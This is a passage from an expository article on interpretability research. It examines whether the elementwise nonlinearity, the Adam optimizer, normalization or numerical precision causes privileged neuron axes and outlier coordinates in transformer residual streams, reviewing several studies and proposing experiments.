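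Neurons can also be useful for studying one network even if they don't recur in others. De Varda and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues (2026), who traced circuits (the sets of connected components behind a particular behaviour) through feed-forward neurons. These circuits were as sparse as those built from the learned features of sparse autoencoders. Neurons can therefore give a compact account of a computation in one network, even if describing the same computation in another seed would require different neurons.

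## Whether the nonlinearity or something else singles out the axes

If neurons match across seeds more closely than rotated neurons do, the symmetry argument shows that something treats the neuron axes differently from their rotations, but it doesn't identify the cause. The nonlinearity is the obvious candidate, but several other parts of a network and its training also act on coordinates one at a time. Separating their effects requires changing each in turn or studying a part of the network where some of them are absent.

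### Candidates for breaking the symmetry

The table lists the main candidates for what singles out the axes. The last column gives a version of each that treats all rotations alike. An experimenter can substitute this version to see whether the axes still stand out.

| Candidate | How it acts on single coordinates | Rotation-symmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise nonlinearity | Applies a function such as the ReLU to each neuron separately | No nonlinearity, or one that rescales the whole vector according to its length |
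| Optimizer | Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's own recent gradients | Gradient descent, or Adam with one shared scale |
| Normalization | LayerNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain | A single gain for all coordinates and no mean subtraction |
| Initialization | Non-Gaussian weights point in some directions more often than in others | Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance |
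| Regularization | A penalty on absolute weights depends on the axes, and dropout sets single coordinates to zero | A penalty on squared weights |
| Numerical precision | The computer rounds each number separately | Enough digits for rounding not to matter |

Two weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 are spread evenly over a square. Its corners are further from the centre than its sides, so the weight vector points towards a corner more often than along an axis. A penalty on absolute weights is 7 for the weights (3, 4) but 5 for (5, 0), which has the same length. A penalty on squared weights is 25 for both.

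Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this changes every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. If the gradient is (4, 1), gradient descent changes the first weight four times as much as the second, while Adam changes both equally. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (2.12, 3.54), and Adam again changes both coordinates equally. Rotating that change back gives (1.41, 0), so Adam has taken a different step on the same problem, one that changes only the first of the original weights.

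Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of the gradient coordinates, since squaring them and then rotating gives a different result from rotating them before squaring. If the coordinates are reordered or their signs are reversed, Adam's updates change in the same way. Adam therefore singles out the coordinate axes as a set, but no particular axis among them.

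Singh also gives an exact criterion for optimizers that use only the current gradient. Let G be the gradient of a weight matrix, with one column for each coordinate to be rotated. The update treats all rotations alike if and only if it has the form

H(GGᵀ)G,

where H can be any matrix-valued function. The entries of GGᵀ are dot products between rows of G, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Gradient descent qualifies, as does an idealized version of Muon, a newer optimizer. Adam, RMSProp and Lion fail.

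To test this in transformers, Singh used the query and key weights of attention heads, which affect the output only through their product, so rotating both together leaves the model's function unchanged. Two copies that differed only by such a rotation stayed indistinguishable when trained with gradient descent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their weights differed by 56 percent in relative size.

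In a test on an artificial loss, *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) found that a variant of Adam depended on the coordinates when it used a separate scale for each one. This dependence shrank to rounding error when all the coordinates shared one scale, so adaptive step sizes do not in themselves single out the axes.

LayerNorm contains a weaker asymmetry. It subtracts the mean of all the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by its gain. Subtracting the mean removes the component along (1, 1, ..., 1), which lies at the same angle to every axis and so favours none of them. The gains act on single coordinates, but the next weight matrix could absorb them, so they can matter only through their effect on training.

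### Outliers in the residual stream

In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity and Adam act along the same axes, so it's hard to tell their effects apart. The residual stream is a better test case because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on it directly. Attention and feed-forward layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so apart from the details of LayerNorm, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices and get a model that computes the same function.

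The residual stream's coordinates should therefore be arbitrary, but Tim Dettmers found that a few of them in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues reproduced this in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test text. A feature pointing in a random direction would contribute only about 1/√1280, or 1/36, of its length to each coordinate.

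To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues had used it to describe one neuron's activations over many tokens. Here it describes all the coordinates of one token's activation vector:

κ = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [(1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²]²,

where d is the number of coordinates and μ their mean. The reasoning is as follows:

1. If the basis is arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction.
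2. One can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian distribution and then rescaling the vector.
3. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of Gaussian quantities is Gaussian.
4. The coordinates of the vector should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3, averaged over many tokens.

Suppose that 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the last is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis down to about 3. The trained model's kurtosis was likewise far above 3 on the native axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

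A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out. Elhage and colleagues note that features with Gaussian activations could also produce a value of 3. Kurtosis gives most weight to the largest coordinates, so it could miss a slight alignment spread over all of them. Because it is computed from a single network, it also can't show whether the same axes recur in another seed.

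### Normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues first replaced LayerNorm with a version that has one gain and doesn't subtract the mean. The model performed equally well, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed. LayerNorm's asymmetry was therefore not necessary for the outliers.

They then tested whether numerical precision singles out the axes. Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one can lose the small one. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 0.5 is still 2,048. A network might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when they rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted its weights to match, the loss barely changed, with differences smaller than those between random seeds.

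Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also vary widely in size. To check, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for every layer, while the other used a separate rotation for each read or write. Both models performed about as well as the original and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream.

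With the shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers' weight matrices take the activations as input. With independent rotations, only small tails remained, mostly in early layers. So the outliers seem to arise when many layers use the same coordinates and each adds a little to the effect. They follow the coordinates in which the weights are stored, the same ones Adam uses.

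This made Adam the most likely cause by elimination. Elhage and colleagues said they had not shown this conclusively, because they had not yet changed the optimizer and some unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

### Changing the optimizer

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (2024), Caples and Neuhaus trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the difference wasn't due to worse performance or less training.

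Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a more selective change in *From Attention to Activation*. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates and rotates the update back. This keeps Adam's adaptive scaling but applies it along the rotated axes instead of the native ones.

They compared optimizers on a version of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. Most of the models also had a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. The standard softmax forces each head's weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to usually attends to the first token. The modified version lets it attend to nothing. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better:

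| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One gain per coordinate | Modified | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Single gain | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single gain | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Single gain | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent | Single gain | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single gain | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
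| OrthoAdam | One gain per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | Single gain | Standard | 323.0 | 27.3 |

(The gradient descent runs were eight times as long as the others. The rows with one gain per coordinate use a version of LayerNorm without mean subtraction.)

RMSProp is essentially Adam without the running average of the gradient, and it still produces outliers, so scaling each coordinate separately is enough to produce them. The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is the most informative, because the two models had almost the same perplexity and differed mainly in the axes along which the optimizer scaled its updates.

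But the last two rows don't fit with Adam being the only cause. With OrthoAdam, giving each coordinate its own gain brought the outliers back. Elhage and colleagues had changed the normalization but kept Adam, so their experiment could show only that the gains weren't necessary. If Adam and the gains can each produce outliers, removing just one of them won't remove the outliers. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary cause, which seems fair for ordinary training.

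It's less clear why the softmax matters, since it acts on attention scores and not on residual coordinates. The first token may account for most of the softmax's effect. In longer runs of the same model with OrthoAdam and the standard softmax, the kurtosis was 446 for the first token and 20 for the others. That doesn't explain why the first token's large values line up with the axes.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) supports the view that Adam singles out the axes. It compares Adam and AdaFactor, which scale each coordinate separately, with versions that do the scaling in a rotated basis. The rotated versions had lower kurtosis across different batch sizes.

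Whether Adam benefits from the native coordinates is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. OrthoAdam performed about as well as Adam, but Zhang, Maes and colleagues found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2025) that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. The results may differ because the rotations mixed different sets of weights.

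### Whether residual axes recur across models

Adam could make some coordinates unusually large without giving them the same role in every seed. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates don't represent meaningful features, while Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with them. Comparing models is a better way to find out whether the axes recur.

De Varda and colleagues did this with the residual stream after each block of 12 language models, averaging the activations over the tokens of each sentence. On average, the native axes scored 0.021 higher than randomly rotated ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The gap was positive in all 12 pairs, though these aren't independent tests because every pair includes Pythia-160M. Across four depths, the gap ranged only from 0.020 to 0.022. The models included three sizes of Mamba, which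 doesn't use attention, so attention can't be the only source of the effect.

They suggest that Adam and the nonlinearity could produce this gap together. A residual coordinate is a weighted sum of what many feed-forward neurons write to it. If Adam concentrates those weights on a few neurons, the coordinate will respond somewhat like them, and if those neurons recur across models, so will the coordinate. Suppose one neuron supplies 10 percent of a coordinate's variance in each of two models, and the two neurons match perfectly. If nothing else in the two coordinates is correlated, the coordinates correlate at 0.10. The effect on the residual stream could therefore be weak even if the neurons match closely.

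This explanation fits the growth of the gap during training, but it is untested, because de Varda and colleagues didn't vary the optimizer.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, seems to contradict this result. McCann compared nine seeds of Pythia-70m, which has 512 residual coordinates. For each pair of seeds and each of seven places in the model, he found the orthogonal matrix R that best maps one seed's activations onto the other's. He concludes that R is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation.

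The practical evidence for a large rotation is fairly strong. McCann trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of feature directions, on one seed and applied them to the others. In most layers, their reconstructions were worse than predicting the mean activation. After rotation by R, they recovered 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

However, McCann's statistical tests are poorly suited to detecting a small preference for the native axes. One test measures the distance between R and a matrix P:

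‖R − P‖² = 2d − 2 tr(PᵀR),

where d is 512. When P reorders the coordinates, tr(PᵀR) is the sum of the entries of R that link each coordinate to its assigned partner. The average distance between R and the identity matrix, which leaves every coordinate in place, was 31.99, almost exactly the 32.00 expected of a random rotation.

But if the two seeds had identical neurons in a different order, R would be a permutation. A random permutation leaves about one coordinate in place, so its distance from the identity is √(1024 − 2), or 31.97. This test can hardly distinguish a perfect match from a random rotation.

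McCann's other main test compares the eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles by which R rotates, with those of random rotations. This test has much the same weakness, because the eigenvalues of a large random permutation are also spread almost evenly over all angles. Typically, only about 7 of 512 eigenvalues would equal exactly 1.

The distance from R to the *nearest* permutation is more useful because it would be zero for a perfect match. McCann reports 29.6 and attributes the small drop from 32.0 to the search for the best permutation. This result rules out anything close to a complete match, but it doesn't rule out a gap as small as the one de Varda and colleagues found.

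A rough calculation puts a random rotation about 29.9 from its nearest permutation. If 10 of the 512 axes matched perfectly and the rest were random, the distance would be about 29.6. If the other axes correlated at about 0.25, those 10 would raise the average correlation by 0.015. That is close to the average gap of 0.014 that de Varda and colleagues measured between fully trained seeds of Pythia, including the 70-million-parameter size. (The calculation is too rough to show that 10 axes really match, and a slight alignment of many axes would have a similar effect.)

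Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a uniformly random rotation. Without any rotation applied, the feature directions that the autoencoders learned from different seeds matched at an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation would turn these directions too, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions should be only about 0.16. The similarity might come from the autoencoders themselves, for example if they started from the same random weights and changed little. Checking this would require comparing their directions before and after training.

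The two studies are therefore compatible. Most of what the seeds share lies off the native axes, as McCann found, but he overstates this result by calling the rotation uniformly random. His tests don't exclude a weak preference for the native axes, and a direct comparison between native and rotated matching scores detects one.

### Moving the nonlinearity to other axes

The experiments with optimizers do not establish whether the nonlinearity can align features by itself. Bird's experiment suggests that it can, because the trained activations clustered around the directions that the nonlinearity singled out rather than around the neuron axes.

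Bird trained small autoencoders to reproduce MNIST or CIFAR images. In one example, the middle layer had 24 neurons, and tanh, an S-shaped function, acted along 48 chosen directions. To rule out the other possible causes, Bird used gradient descent with momentum, Gaussian initial weights, and no normalization or regularization. He also put no nonlinearity immediately before the layer he examined, so any clustering had to come from the learned weights and not from the shape of the function's output.

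The spotlight resonance method then measured where the activations pointed:

1. Choose two of the directions along which the nonlinearity acts.
2. Rotate a reference vector b through the plane that contains them.
3. At each angle, count the share of activation vectors whose cosine similarity to b is at least 0.9, which means that they lie within 26 degrees of it.
4. Repeat for the other pairs of directions and see whether the share peaks whenever b points along one of them.

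After training, the share peaked clearly at the chosen directions. In some planes it varied by around 90 percent of the dataset, while in many others it stayed near zero, so the activations clustered around only some of the available directions. Before training, the share was very low everywhere.

This is good evidence that a nonlinearity can align activations with particular axes without help from Adam. It doesn't show that the nonlinearity has a larger effect than Adam when both are present, and the networks were much smaller than GPT-2. Each measurement was also made within a single network. Activations in networks trained from two seeds could both cluster around the chosen directions but use different ones, or use the same ones for different features.

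### Training networks towards a reference network's axes

Srivastava and colleagues trained 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle-CNNs towards or away from a reference network's axes, and those trained towards them were more accurate. Changes in geometry could explain the difference. The experiment also varied the target axes but not the nonlinearity, so it can't show whether the nonlinearity singles out the axes.

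The result therefore doesn't show why some axes are more useful. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinearity, but all the networks they describe are standard designs with nonlinear activation functions. One test would be to repeat the experiment in linear networks, using rotated copies of the reference layer as targets. Later layers could undo the rotation exactly, so training towards the rotated targets should not reduce accuracy. If it reduced accuracy only in networks with a nonlinearity, the nonlinearity would be the likely reason.

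For the matching neurons in GPT-2, the most direct test would compare seeds trained in four ways, with the nonlinearity and Adam's scaling each acting on either the native axes or a fixed set of rotated axes. Bird's functions could apply the nonlinearity along the rotated axes, and a version of OrthoAdam with the same rotation in every seed could do the same for the scaling. Researchers could then measure whether the seeds match better along the native axes or the rotated ones. If the matches followed the nonlinearity wherever Adam's scaling acted, the scaling would not be needed to explain them. If the seeds matched closely only when both acted on the same axes, neither alone would explain the matches.
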